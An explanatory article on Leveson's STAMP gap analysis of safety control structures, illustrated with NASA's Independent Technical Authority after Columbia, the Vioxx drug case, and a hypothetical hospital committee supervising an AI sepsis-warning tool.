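# Gap analysis of organisational safety control structures for AI oversight

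## Safety control structures and what counts as a gap

Gap analysis checks whether the people and organisations around a hazardous system together do everything its safety depends on. An analyst lists the conditions that must hold for the system to be safe, traces each one to whoever is responsible for it, and looks for conditions that nobody enforces or that are enforced too weakly or too late. Nancy Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, described the method as one step in a wider approach to safety, and her group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it by analysing NASA's management after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The method can also be applied to an AI system that a company builds, a hospital uses and a regulator watches, because its safety also depends on several organisations and a duty can be left with none of them.

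### Accidents as failures of control

Safety engineers have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, the tank bursts, and fragments injure someone. On this view, preventing an accident means breaking the chain with stronger parts, spare parts or barriers.

Many modern accidents happen without any part breaking. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook for engineers, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft with sensors on its legs to detect touchdown. The sensors normally gave false signals as the legs unfolded, but nobody had included this in the software's requirements. Although the sensors, software and engines all worked as their designers specified, the software registered a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

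Leveson's alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which attributes losses to inadequate control of a system. Broken parts still count as causes, but the analyst must also ask why the arrangements for preventing or containing the breakage did not work. STAMP is based on the view that safety is a property of whole systems. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a bench, but its safety depends on the plant around it. Leveson gives the example of a gun, which is as reliable in a crowded mall as in an empty desert but less safe in the mall.

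*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that employees can each do their jobs reliably and still compromise safety, because most organisations' main purpose is something other than safety. Before the Columbia accident, NASA gave its shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to a launch deadline, while its managers maintained that safety came first. A review of each employee's performance would not have revealed this conflict between the deadline and the stated priority.

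STAMP is hard to refute, since after any accident one can say that some control was inadequate. Leveson and Thomas themselves call it a set of assumptions about how accidents happen. It is fairer to judge STAMP by whether looking for missing controls finds problems that other methods miss.

### One control loop

In the simplest case, a thermostat is the controller and the room is the controlled process. Switching the heater on or off is the control action, and a sensor provides feedback by measuring the current temperature. The thermostat also contains a process model, which here consists of the latest reading, the temperature someone has set, and a rule about how the heater affects the room.

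Leveson lists four things that any controller needs: a goal, a way to act, a model of the process, and a way to observe it. Losing any one of them is enough to lose control. For example, a thermostat with its sensor next to the radiator will switch off the heating in a cold room, although no component is faulty. Leveson also stresses that control can be no better than the measurements that reach the controller. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators commanded a valve to move and saw an indicator that it had moved, but the indicator was wired to show only that power had reached the valve.

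A committee can be a controller in the same way as a thermostat. In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI tool to warn nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a committee of doctors, nurses and IT staff supervises the tool. The controlled process is the tool as the wards use it, including the nurses who answer its warnings or ignore them. The committee's control actions are approving the tool, setting how readily it gives a warning, and suspending it. Its feedback is whatever information reaches its meetings, such as counts of warnings, complaints and incident reports. Its process model is what the members believe about how well the tool works on this hospital's patients.

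The committee differs most from the thermostat in that last part. A thermostat gets new readings automatically, while the committee's belief may rest on a study from before the purchase. If the vendor has since changed the software, that belief can become false without any member noticing. Leveson traces accidents most often to this kind of mismatch, in which a controller acts sensibly on an outdated picture of the process.

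A control action can be unsafe in four ways, and all of them apply to committees as well as to machines. The committee may fail to suspend a tool that has stopped working. It may take a step that is itself harmful, such as approving a bad update. It may do the right thing at the wrong time. Or it may stop too soon, say by lifting a suspension before anyone has checked the repair. (Carrying on with an action for too long belongs under the same heading as stopping too soon.)

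### From the legislature to the ward

The committee is also a controlled process for hospital managers, who appoint it, pay for its time and expect reports from it. The managers in turn answer to regulators and courts. These stacked loops form the safety control structure, which consists of the people, organisations and machines that keep a system safe, and the commands and information that pass between them. The table follows the operating side of Leveson's general model of a regulated American industry such as air transport.

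| Level | What it sends down | What comes back up to it |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Laws | Government reports, lobbying, hearings, news of accidents |
| Regulators, industry and user associations, unions, insurers, courts | Regulations, standards, certification, penalties, case law | Incident reports, operations and maintenance reports, notices of changes, whistleblowers |
| Company management | Safety policy, company standards, resources | Operations reports |
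| Operations management | Work instructions | Problem reports, audit reports, requests for changes |
| Operators and automatic controllers | Commands to the equipment | Sensor readings |

A second column of controllers, beside this one, covers development, and safety depends on the two columns exchanging information. An aircraft manufacturer has to tell airlines what flight conditions it assumed, and the airlines have to tell the manufacturer how the aircraft behaves in service. The developer of an AI tool and the hospital using it have to exchange the same kinds of information.

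Each level needs its own process model, and the models differ in how detailed they are. The manager of an oil refinery needs to know the state of the safety equipment and of staff training. The chief executive of the parent company needs far less detail on any one refinery but a wider view of all of them.

In a diagram of the control structure, height represents authority. Downward arrows are control actions and upward arrows are feedback. Leveson and Thomas warn that an arrow from regulator to company means only that the regulator has some way to send an instruction. The regulator may not send one, and the company may not comply. Under the model, someone suitable must hold each responsibility, but this need not be a regulator. Leveson would prefer company management to take responsibility, since it directly controls design and operation, with government stepping in where companies cannot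 or will not.

### From a hazard to a requirement

To identify which responsibilities should exist, the analyst starts with the losses people want to avoid, such as deaths or injuries, and works back to hazards. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss when outside conditions are bad enough. For example, the release of toxic gas from a chemical plant is a hazard. Whether anyone dies may depend on the wind and on who lives nearby, which the plant's designers do not control. Analysts focus on the hazard because someone inside the system can do something about it.

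Turning a hazard into a safety requirement mostly means negating it. Leveson uses the example of automatic train doors. The hazard "door opens while train is in motion" becomes the requirement that doors stay closed while the train is in motion. "Train starts with door open" becomes the requirement that the train cannot move with any door open. But requirements can conflict. Doors must open only when the train is properly stopped at a platform, yet passengers must also be able to get out between stations in an emergency. Writing both requirements down early forces the designers to resolve the conflict while they still have options.

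For the hospital, one hazard might be that the tool stays in use while it misses more sepsis patients than the committee judged acceptable. Inverting this gives the requirement that the tool must not stay in use once it misses more than that. Leveson and Thomas add another form of requirement for when the hazard occurs anyway. In this case, if the tool does miss more patients than that, somebody must detect it, and the wards must switch to another way of spotting sepsis. The analyst leaves technical solutions and job titles out of both requirements so as not to rule out better answers, and then asks who in the present structure ensures that each requirement is met.

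### Five kinds of finding

Leveson defines gap analysis narrowly, as a search for requirements that nobody enforces. She then asks whether the structure could effectively enforce the rest. Together, these steps lead to five kinds of finding: a requirement that nobody enforces, overlapping responsibilities, missing feedback, a controller without the authority or means to act, and control that comes too late.

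The simplest of these gaps is a requirement that nobody is responsible for meeting. Suppose the hospital's committee approves new tools and the vendor maintains existing ones. The committee does not review an update to the sepsis tool because the tool is not new, and the vendor does not test the update on the hospital's patients because it has no access to them. Nobody has neglected a duty, and each job description may be correct on its own, so reading them one at a time does not reveal the gap. Leveson also notes that job descriptions seldom list safety duties separately.

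An overlap exists when several controllers are responsible for the same requirement without a clear division of the work. The requirement can then go unmet, just as if nobody were responsible for it. A rocket carrying a Milstar satellite failed because of a typing error in the flight data that its software used. No one had tested the software with the actual data, because each testing group assumed that another was doing it. Overlaps can also produce contradictory orders. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots received conflicting instructions from the onboard collision-avoidance system and the air traffic controller.

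Shared responsibility is a fault only when there is no workable rule for resolving conflicts, and aviation has both of those protections on purpose. Leveson cites a steel industry study, reported by the accident researcher Leplat, in which 67 percent of technical incidents with material damage happened where activities overlapped, although these areas made up a small share of all activity. This is second-hand evidence from one industry, but it suggests checking areas of overlap first.

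Missing feedback is harder to see from inside, because a controller may receive plenty of information but not the piece that matters. The hospital's committee might get a monthly count of warnings and of how many were correct. Patients the tool missed produced no warning, so they appear in neither count, and somebody would have to go through the medical records to find them. Sometimes people in the organisation have the information, but it doesn't reach the controller. Before the loss of the shuttle Challenger, people at NASA had long known that the second O-ring, a seal in the booster rocket, did not provide a real back-up. Nobody entered this in the Marshall Space Flight Center's database, and those who decided to launch did not know it.

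A gap also exists when a controller knows about a problem but cannot act on it. Leveson insists that every responsibility needs matching authority and accountability, along with the resources and skills to do the work. Leveson and Thomas observe that drawing the control structure sometimes makes this flaw obvious, because the diagram shows a controller that receives feedback but has no useful control action. For example, a hospital data analyst may see the tool deteriorate but have no power to do more than send a memo. A gap analysis that checks only whether someone is assigned to monitor the tool will count that duty as covered.

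The remaining problem is timing. Suppose the committee receives a report every three months, meets two weeks after the report closes, and needs another week to get the tool switched off. A fault that starts the day after one report closes will then run for about sixteen weeks, even if everyone follows the procedure. Whether that is a gap depends on how quickly the fault harms patients, and with sepsis sixteen weeks is plainly too long. Leveson writes that a common answer to such delays is to delegate to a lower level that gets its information sooner. Here, that might mean letting a senior doctor on the ward suspend the tool. Faster feedback can also help. Water utilities, for example, measure leftover chlorine for a quick sign of contamination and analyse samples for a slower, more accurate one.

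### How this differs from a compliance gap analysis

Many organisations use "gap analysis" in another sense, to mean a compliance gap analysis, in which someone goes through a standard or law clause by clause and records where the organisation's practice falls short. Because the list of duties comes from the standard or law, this method cannot find a duty that the document omits.

Suppose a standard requires hospitals to test an AI tool before first use and to train the staff who will use it. A hospital that does both passes with no gaps. If the standard doesn't cover updates, the results won't include the unreviewed update described above. An analysis that starts from the hazard finds it, because the tool must not stay in use once it misses too many patients, whether or not anyone has legislated for that requirement.

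Such omissions are likely in a fast-moving field. Leveson notes that standards can take years to develop or change, and can lag behind current technology and practice. She also doubts that any universal list of requirements could be adequate, since the few that apply to every organisation are too general to be of much use in analysing risk.

Compliance analysis has some advantages over hazard-based analysis. It shows whether an organisation is breaking the law, which hazard-based analysis is not meant to do, and two reviewers using the same standard start from the same list of requirements. In a hazard-based analysis, analysts first have to identify the hazards and derive the requirements from them. Leveson concedes that no tool exists for identifying hazards, that the work takes expertise and subjective judgement, and that no set of hazards is right or wrong beyond what the stakeholders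 agree to avoid. If the stakeholders all overlook a hazard, the requirement that would have followed from it will be missing too.

### "Oversight" and "control"

Writers on AI often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025) try to separate them in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. For them, control is operational and happens before or during an event, for instance when a program blocks an output outside fixed limits. Oversight either belongs to policy and governance or happens after the event, as with audits, appeals and incident reports. They call the two together "supervision".

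Leveson uses "control" much more broadly than Manheim and Homewood, to include laws, management, insurance and even culture, so that a regulator's fine and a thermostat's signal are both control actions. From here on, "control" has that broad sense, and "oversight" means the part of the control structure in which people and organisations supervise an AI system. Manheim and Homewood's definitions would class the hospital committee's yearly review of the tool as oversight and an automatic cut-off as control. In Leveson's terms, both belong to the same structure, and the analyst checks whether each has what it needs to work.

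The narrower distinction is still useful as a warning. Manheim and Homewood argue that oversight meant to prevent harm ultimately depends on control, because testers who find a dangerous fault before release don't prevent any harm until somebody fixes the fault or holds the system back.

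## How the gap analysis works: the study of NASA's Independent Technical Authority

Leveson's group developed its gap analysis in 2005 by studying the Independent Technical Authority, a new part of NASA's management. NASA set up the Authority after the space shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven crew members. Insulating foam from the fuel tank had damaged the shuttle during launch, but the investigators also examined how NASA made decisions about safety.

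### Why NASA created the Authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the remnants of a once-strong safety programme at NASA, although NASA had said in its first briefings to the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. The board concluded that the accident happened partly because the safety programme was not independent of the shuttle programme's manager, who also had to keep to a budget and a launch schedule.

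NASA had tried to fix such problems before. Leveson, Barrett and colleagues (2005) argue in *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture* that the protections NASA introduced after the loss of the shuttle Challenger slowly weakened, until the same pressure to perform contributed to the loss of Columbia.

The board recommended a technical authority with full control over technical requirements and waivers (permissions to depart from a requirement). The model was SUBSAFE, the US Navy's safety programme for nuclear submarines, in which a separate authority, rather than the programme manager, makes safety decisions. NASA recruited people with SUBSAFE experience to help design its own version.

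In the original design, NASA's chief engineer held the authority and delegated parts of it to senior engineers called technical warrant holders. A system warrant holder was responsible for one system, and a discipline warrant holder for one engineering specialism across the agency. Both relied on "trusted agents", engineers who represented them on boards and screened change requests while still working on projects.

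NASA planned to assess the Authority early on and asked the group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to help decide what to measure. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) acknowledge that the Authority's own programme in the chief engineer's office partly funded their work.

### The seven steps

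Dulac, Owens and colleagues (2007), in *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis*, set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. Identify the hazard and derive safety requirements from it.
2. Model the safety control structure.
3. Trace each requirement to the parties responsible for it, and look for gaps and overlaps.
4. Work out how each party could carry out its responsibilities unsafely.
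5. Sort the resulting risks by how soon, and by what means, someone should examine them.
6. Simulate how the organisation might change over time.
7. Write the findings and recommendations.

Strictly speaking, only step 3 is gap analysis. It depends on the requirements and the model from steps 1 and 2. The later steps are meant to find problems that remain even when every requirement has an owner.

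### One hazard and 18 requirements

The group defined a single system hazard: poor engineering and management decision-making that leads to an accident. This is much vaguer than a train moving with its door open, which anyone can see, because people often recognise a poor decision only afterwards. Negating the hazard would also give a useless requirement, that engineers and managers must not make poor decisions. The group therefore had to spell out what good decision-making at NASA would involve.

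The study's four general requirements are refined into 18 specific ones. Many came from general principles of safety management, and others from the Challenger and Columbia accident reports and other criticism of NASA.

| | NASA must: |
|---|---|
| **1** | **Put safety first in technical decisions** |
| 1a | Set, apply, enforce and maintain up-to-date safety standards that protect astronauts, the workforce and the public |
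| 1b | Keep safety-related technical decisions independent of cost, schedule and other programme concerns |
| 1c | Base safety-related decisions on correct, complete and current information |
| 1d | Consider both safety and programme concerns openly in final decisions |
| 1e | Assess and improve the way it makes safety-related decisions |
| **2** | **Have highly qualified experts make safety-related technical decisions, with wide participation by the workforce** |
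| 2a | Use credible people, technical requirements and tools |
| 2b | Make clear who has authority, responsibility and accountability |
| 2c | Obtain the approval of the assigned technical decision-maker before a programme acts on a safety-related decision |
| 2d | Enable and encourage all employees and contractors to contribute |
| **3** | **Have safety analyses available, and use them, from the earliest stages to the end of a system's life** |
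| 3a | Produce high-quality hazard analyses |
| 3b | Have staff who are capable of producing them |
| 3c | Train engineers and managers to use the results in their decisions |
| 3d | Give hazard analysis enough resources |
| 3e | Get the results to everyone who needs them in time, including contractors |
| 3f | Extend and update the analyses as the design changes and tests bring new experience |
| 3g | Keep hazard logs during operations and check whether each in-flight anomaly could contribute to a hazard |
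| **4** | **Let people express technical concerns fully, and resolve the resulting conflicts** |
| 4a | Create channels for raising concerns and procedures for settling them |
| 4b | Create appeals channels for complaints about the safety decision-making structure itself |

Some of these requirements are easier to check than others. An analyst can learn from NASA's documents whether anyone has the job of training managers (3c). Judging whether hazard analyses are of high quality (3a) requires reading them, and two experts may disagree. There was also some choice in how to group the requirements: in their 2005 paper, Dulac and colleagues made credible decision-making one of the four general requirements, but the 2007 version, which the table follows, puts it under expertise.

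### The structure on paper

The group then modelled the safety control structure of NASA's manned space programme with the Authority added. The model includes about twenty parties, from Congress and the White House down to individual engineers and contractors. For each party, the group recorded its safety responsibilities, the information it received and sent, the feedback it needed and the ways its control might be inadequate. For most, the group also recorded the process model the party needed and the pressures that might affect its behaviour.

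Much of the information about the Authority came from NASA's implementation plan of March 2005. Under that plan, for example, a system warrant holder had to approve the system's technical requirements, any changes to them, and the plans for verifying that the system met them.

NASA was documenting the Authority carefully at the time, so the group could start from written responsibilities. For organisations with less documentation, Leveson suggests interviews to find out how the structure actually works. Interviews would be useful even with good documents, because these only record what people are supposed to do.

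### Tracing a requirement to its owners

In step 3, the group listed every party whose responsibilities contributed to each requirement. The resulting responsibility map has five parties for requirement 1a, on safety standards.

| Party | Responsibility under requirement 1a |
|---|---|
| Chief engineer | Develop, monitor and maintain technical standards and policy |
| Discipline warrant holders | Recommend which standards to develop or update first; lead or join that work; approve standards within their specialism, subject to the chief engineer's approval for the whole agency |
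| Discipline trusted agents | Represent the discipline warrant holders on standards committees |
| NASA Technical Standards Program | Coordinate with warrant holders when creating or updating standards |
| Headquarters Office of Safety and Mission Assurance | Develop general standards for safety, reliability and quality processes, including hazard analysis; ensure that safety policies and procedures are adequate and properly documented |

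The chief engineer had the main responsibility, and the other four parties contributed. The plan divided some of this work clearly. For example, the discipline warrant holder approved a specialist standard first, and the chief engineer then made the final decision.

An analyst also has to compare the wording of the requirement with that of the responsibilities. Requirement 1a covers setting, applying, enforcing and maintaining standards, but the responsibilities in the table are mostly about writing and updating them. The chief engineer's duties, listed elsewhere, covered enforcement because they included ensuring that projects complied with their technical requirements. Without that duty, requirement 1a would have had a gap even with five owners.

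### What the map revealed

The clearest gap concerned requirement 4b, on complaints about the safety structure itself. Under the plan, an engineer who thought a design was unsafe could take the concern to a warrant holder. But the plan defined no way to complain about a warrant holder's decisions or to report that another part of the Authority was not working, because all the channels went through the warrant holders.

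The group could find this gap only because it had written requirement 4b. If the list had ended at 4a, an analyst would have seen that NASA had channels for raising concerns and counted the duty as covered.

NASA had also assigned nobody to ensure that engineers and managers learned to use hazard analyses in their decisions (requirement 3c), so it could have produced excellent analyses that had little effect on what it built. Responsibility for the rest of the hazard analysis process was scattered and poorly defined. The group had trouble establishing who would ensure that the work had enough resources, that analyses were updated and hazard logs kept, and that every anomaly was evaluated (3d, 3f and 3g).

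The plan assigned requirement 1e, on assessing and improving decision-making, to the chief engineer, who was to review the Authority periodically. But it had no continual process for learning from problems and adjusting the Authority between those reviews, so the group recommended adding one.

The overlaps arose mainly because NASA was moving work between offices. Safety offices at NASA's centres had previously done much of the safety engineering, and NASA planned to move this work to the Authority. Leveson agreed with moving hazard analysis into engineering, but objected that NASA's documents were ambiguous about who would perform many of the tasks after the move.

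NASA also divided responsibility for standards without drawing a clear line. The Office of Safety and Mission Assurance kept some standards, such as those for conducting hazard analyses and for designing spacecraft that carry people, while the Authority took over others. NASA did not clearly divide the job of checking that people followed the plans, which Leveson thought belonged with the assurance office. Each office could therefore leave a task to the other, or the two could issue conflicting standards.

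### From responsibilities to 250 risks

A requirement can have an owner and still go unmet, as happened with the painkiller Vioxx. In step 4, the group therefore used STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis method, to ask how each party might exercise its control unsafely. It adapted the four types of unsafe control action to the Authority's work:

- The Authority makes or approves an unsafe decision.
- It rejects a safe decision, which hinders NASA's work and costs the Authority support.
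- It takes too long to decide, which reduces both its influence and its support.
- It makes a good decision that has too little effect on how NASA designs, builds and operates its systems.

The group applied these types to each responsibility and left out combinations that made no sense. The chief engineer's duty to develop and maintain standards had four risks. NASA might not create the standards it needs, or it might create inadequate ones. Outside pressure might weaken good standards through a series of changes. Standards might also stay the same when the conditions they were written for change.

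Handling waiver requests too slowly can be as dangerous as handling them too leniently. A system warrant holder might approve an unsafe waiver, or approve designs without checking them until waivers became routine. But if the warrant holder took too long over each request, engineers might start to bypass the approval process. Requiring more review of every waiver could therefore reduce the risk of unsafe approvals but increase the risk that engineers avoid the process.

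The group then looked for causes. A warrant holder might approve an unsafe waiver because of poor information, inadequate training, cost or schedule pressure, lack of management support, or too little time to evaluate the request. These causes need different remedies. For example, training will not help a warrant holder who understands the danger but gives in to pressure.

The group also used the responsibility map to check for coordination risks, which come from overlapping responsibilities. It looked for them wherever several parties had similar responsibilities under the same requirement.

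The MIT group identified about 250 risks. Meanwhile, risk experts in NASA's own exercise identified about 100 by interviewing people involved with the Authority and holding meetings to discuss risks. The MIT group did not know NASA's results, but Leveson reports that its list included every risk on NASA's list.

Leveson points out that there is no way to tell whether NASA's experts missed the 150 additional risks or considered and discarded them. Her group also included more parties in its analysis, such as Congress and the White House, though she attributes only a small part of the difference in numbers to this. NASA had the narrower aim of deciding what its coming assessment should cover.

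Leveson notes another problem with counting risks: many of the 250 were closely related, because parties with related responsibilities produce related risks. If an unsafe decision passes through three people, for instance, the method can list a version of the same risk for each of them. The stronger evidence for the method is that it independently reproduced all of NASA's risks, although this rests on the MIT group's own comparison of the two lists.

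### Sorting the risks

Most of the 250 risks seemed important, but NASA could not examine them all in one special assessment. In step 5, the group sorted them into three classes.

An immediate concern was a substantial risk that NASA should include in its near-term assessment. A longer-term concern was also substantial but belonged in a later assessment, either because the risk would grow with time or because evaluating it required more knowledge of how the system or its surroundings behaved. The last class, standard process, covered important concerns that NASA could handle through ordinary means such as inspections, without an extensive special assessment.

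For example, the group treated support for the Authority within NASA as an immediate concern, since the Authority could not survive without it. Finding good successors to the first warrant holders was a longer-term concern. Whether the best engineers would want the job depended partly on how the first holders performed, which nobody could know at the start.

The classes show when and how to examine a risk, not how severe it is. A standard-process risk could still cause a fatal accident. The group put risks in that class because NASA already had suitable ways to deal with them, so the classification is only as good as those processes.

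### Simulating success and collapse

The first five steps examine the Authority at a single point in time. Earlier reforms at NASA had weakened, so the group also wanted to know whether this one would last. To find out, it used system dynamics, a way of simulating how quantities in an organisation influence one another over time.

Dulac and colleagues explain the method with a model of news spreading among 100 people, one of whom knows the news at the start. The rate at which the others learn it is:

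*rate = (people who know × people who do not know) ÷ 100*

The rate starts at 0.99 people per unit of time, rises to 25 when half of the people know the news, and then falls. At first, each person who learns the news makes it spread faster, which is a reinforcing loop. Later, the spread slows because fewer people are left to tell, which is a balancing loop. Larger models combine many such loops and add delays between causes and effects.

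Leveson's group had built a model of the shuttle programme in an earlier study of NASA's safety culture. In a simplified version, successful launches raise expectations, which increases the pressure to launch. Success also makes people complacent, so they cut back on safety efforts. An accident may not follow for years, so the cuts appear harmless and the pressure for further cuts grows. The model suggested that NASA should look carefully at safety just when the programme seems most successful.

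The group altered this model to include the Authority. The new version had nine connected parts, covering areas such as launch rates, staff skills, the ageing of the shuttles and how NASA learned from incidents. The group then ran the model 200 times, each time randomly varying the inputs that described the Authority by up to 30 percent above or below their starting values and adding a serious incident or accident near the end. The plotted results cover 1,000 simulated months, or about 83 years.

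The runs showed two patterns. In the more common one, seen in more than 75 percent of runs, the Authority quickly became effective and credible, then declined slowly as success led to complacency. Its effectiveness eventually levelled off, and risk stayed low for a long time.

In the other runs, the Authority rose quickly and then collapsed. This happened when several weaknesses combined, such as too few resources and too little power over operational decisions. Once accidents began, NASA put more resources into safety analysis, but by then the Authority had lost too much credibility to make good use of them. Its staff became overwhelmed and issued many waivers to keep the shuttles flying.

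The 75 percent depends on the starting values the group chose and on its decision to vary them by 30 percent. A wider range or a less favourable starting point could have given a different proportion, so the figure is not an estimate of the real Authority's chance of success. The finding that the Authority could either last or collapse is more useful, because the group could look for the conditions that separated the two outcomes.

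Dulac and colleagues tested the model's nine parts separately, partly by removing important feedback loops and checking that each part still behaved reasonably. For instance, with no budget or schedule pressure, the resources for safety should stay constant. Such tests can show whether the model follows sensibly from its own assumptions, but not whether NASA would behave in the same way.

### Waivers and open incidents as warning signs

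The simulations also helped the group choose what NASA should measure. In the model, outstanding waivers accumulated only after risk had begun to rise quickly. If NASA relied on the number of waivers, which people often take as a sign of growing risk, it might therefore see the warning too late to act on it.

The number of incidents and problems under investigation was more promising, because it rose at the same time as risk. The group called it a leading indicator because NASA could use it to notice the rising risk before it led to a loss, even though the number did not rise first.

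In the model, a growing number of investigations could also make matters worse. At first, the Authority's staff respond to a larger workload by investigating faster. If the work keeps growing, they begin to cut corners and their corrective actions become less effective. Eventually they cannot keep up, and the backlog of unresolved problems grows. The group took this as a reason to spread technical decision-making among more people.

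A low number of open incidents could also be misleading, since warrant holders might not be hearing about problems. Dulac and colleagues suggested checking the count against an independent source, such as NASA's database of reported problems, and using several measures together. They also proposed tracking the Authority's ability to keep recruiting the best engineers. People inside an organisation know which jobs carry prestige, so a fall in the quality of applicants could show that the Authority was losing influence.

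The group also used the model to compare the risks from step 4. About three quarters of the 250 risks corresponded to a variable in the model, and the group rated each of these low, medium or high according to how much its variable changed across simulations. The remaining quarter had no matching variable, so this comparison could not help NASA decide how much attention they deserved.

The simulation work also highlighted a weakness in the Authority's independence. Warrant holders had separate budgets and managers, which protected them from pressure over cost and schedule. Trusted agents lacked this protection because they also worked on the projects. Warrant holders who relied on them could therefore be formally independent and still receive information shaped by project pressures.

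### The recommendations and the Authority's later history

The procedure ended with a report to NASA's chief engineer in June 2005. The report contained recommended changes to policies and to the Authority's structure, along with leading indicators and other measures for monitoring safety in the manned space programme.

The MIT group warned that NASA was changing the Authority so quickly that the group's models, only months old, already needed updating. In August 2005, NASA's inspector general, its independent auditor, reported that the planned structure posed some risks to the Authority's independence. The inspector general made no recommendations on that structure because NASA was revising it.

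NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2005), issued that November, raised a further concern that the revised Authority might not be what the Columbia board had envisioned if it relied on the directors of NASA's centres for its independence. That arrangement would work only if the directors kept strictly to their duties to the institution, as opposed to its programmes, and avoided the informal chains of command that had contributed to the disaster. The inspector general also noted that NASA had not given the shuttle programme's safety staff the separate funding and reporting lines that the board had recommended.

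NASA moved the Authority from the chief engineer to the centre directors. In the original design, each director was supposed to protect the Authority's independence at their centre. Now the directors were in charge of the Authority, so an analyst would have to trace requirement 1b, on independence from cost and schedule, again. The Authority's later record is also not a fair test of the simulation, which modelled a different arrangement.

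NASA employees still disagreed about safety responsibilities after the reorganisation began. For a later study of the agency's new exploration programme, Dulac and colleagues interviewed 44 employees and asked most of them who should hold various safety duties, such as approving hazard analyses or deciding what counted as an anomaly. The 29 who answered disagreed to some extent about every duty.

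## Why assigned duties can still fail: the drug Vioxx

Once the responsibility map shows who should meet each requirement, the analyst has to ask whether they can. Vioxx, a painkiller from the American company Merck, is a useful case because several parties had a duty to watch for its side effects, yet it stayed on sale for more than five years. Couturier (2010) analysed the drug's history in a master's thesis supervised by Leveson, *A case study of Vioxx using STAMP*. Leveson and Couturier later gave a shorter account, written with doctors and drug-safety researchers, in *Applying System Engineering to Pharmaceutical Safety*.

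### Five years on sale

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell, approved Vioxx in May 1999 for arthritis and acute pain. Vioxx relieved pain no better than older drugs but was expected to cause less stomach bleeding. Gurkipal Singh, a doctor at Stanford, told the Senate Finance Committee in November 2004 that he and his colleagues had estimated that such bleeding caused 16,500 deaths a year.

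To prove the advantage, Merck ran a trial called VIGOR, in which about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. Those on Vioxx had fewer stomach problems but five times the rate of heart attacks. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist who later co-wrote the paper with Leveson, told the senators that if 1,000 such patients took Vioxx instead of naproxen for a year, there would probably be 24 fewer stomach and gut problems, about eight of them serious, and six more heart attacks.

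Merck announced the results in March 2000 and argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, not that Vioxx had damaged them. VIGOR could not settle this by itself because it had no placebo group. The label did not mention the heart risk until April 2002, and then only under "Precautions", which is less prominent than "Warnings". Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after the placebo-controlled APPROVe trial showed about twice the risk of heart attack or stroke.

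Nobody knows how many people Vioxx harmed. David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, told the committee that his study with the health insurer Kaiser Permanente implied nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. He got 88,000 to 139,000 using the risks from Merck's own two trials. Couturier cites an estimated 27,000 deaths, but this seems to be a misreading, because Graham's similar figure includes people who survived. All of these numbers are projections from a measured risk and the number of users.

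### A map with no missing owner

Most engineered systems are safe when they do nothing, as a missile is when it stays in its silo, but withholding a drug can harm patients. Leveson and colleagues therefore started from hazards on both sides, including the public taking an unsafe drug and patients going without an effective treatment they need. The resulting requirements included that someone must monitor drugs on sale for adverse events, meaning harm to a patient that the drug may have caused, and that someone must withdraw, restrict or relabel a drug that turns out to be unsafe.

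They traced each requirement to whoever was responsible for it, as the group had done at NASA, and found no obvious gap. The FDA, the drug companies and doctors were all responsible for monitoring.

As at NASA, the result depends partly on how the analysts worded the requirements. Suppose the list had also required someone to make sure that, when a trial suggests a serious risk, a study confirms it or rules it out. Merck could have run that study, but the FDA had little power to insist. According to *Drug Safety* (2006), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the FDA could require studies of a drug already on sale only in a few situations, such as to establish safe use in children. The narrower requirement would have exposed a gap at once. But it is easy to write with hindsight, and an analyst in 1999 might well have missed it. Checking whether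 each owner can do its job gives analysts a second chance to find the same problem.

### Three parties watching one drug

Shared monitoring can work well if the parties pool what they know, but like other overlapping duties, it can fail in two ways. The first is that each party assumes another is acting. A doctor whose patient has a heart attack may not report it, assuming the company's trials would have picked up any danger. The company can take the lack of reports as a sign that the drug is safe, while the FDA waits for the company to study the question. Leveson and colleagues warn that problems can then go unnoticed for some time, even though all three parties have a duty to look for them.

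In the second, the parties take conflicting actions. In September 2001, the FDA told Merck in a letter to stop misleading doctors about Vioxx's effects on the heart. Merck was still promoting the drug heavily, so doctors were getting different messages from its sales staff and the regulator. The FDA's own actions also conflicted. Graham testified that the agency approved Vioxx for children with rheumatoid arthritis in August 2004, the same month he presented findings against using it at high doses.

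These failures need different remedies. If each party is waiting for the others, the analyst should recommend giving one of them the lead. If they are taking conflicting actions, they need a rule about whose decision prevails and on what grounds. GAO found that the FDA had no established criteria for which safety action to take or when, so staff settled disagreements case by case. In 2004, for example, FDA safety staff recommended the strongest type of warning for Bextra, a similar painkiller, and the office that had to approve it took about five months to agree.

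### Four kinds of unsafe control action

The analyst next applies the four types of unsafe control action to each party, as the group did at NASA. The history of Vioxx has an example of each type.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example from Vioxx |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes a necessary action, or someone carries it out inadequately | Neither Merck nor the FDA arranged a large trial to measure the heart risk, although an FDA reviewer had raised the concern before approval |
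| Someone takes an action that is itself unsafe | Doctors prescribed Vioxx to people with heart disease, who made up 42 percent of users in one study |
| Someone takes the right action too late or at the wrong time | The label mentioned the heart risk about two years after Merck announced the VIGOR results |
| Someone stops an action too soon or continues it too long | By Graham's account, the FDA director responsible for Vioxx thought that nothing more needed doing once the agency had changed the label |

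An event can belong to more than one type. The label change, for example, was late and arguably also inadequate because of where the FDA put the information. This overlap doesn't matter much, because the types are meant to prompt the analyst to look for different problems.

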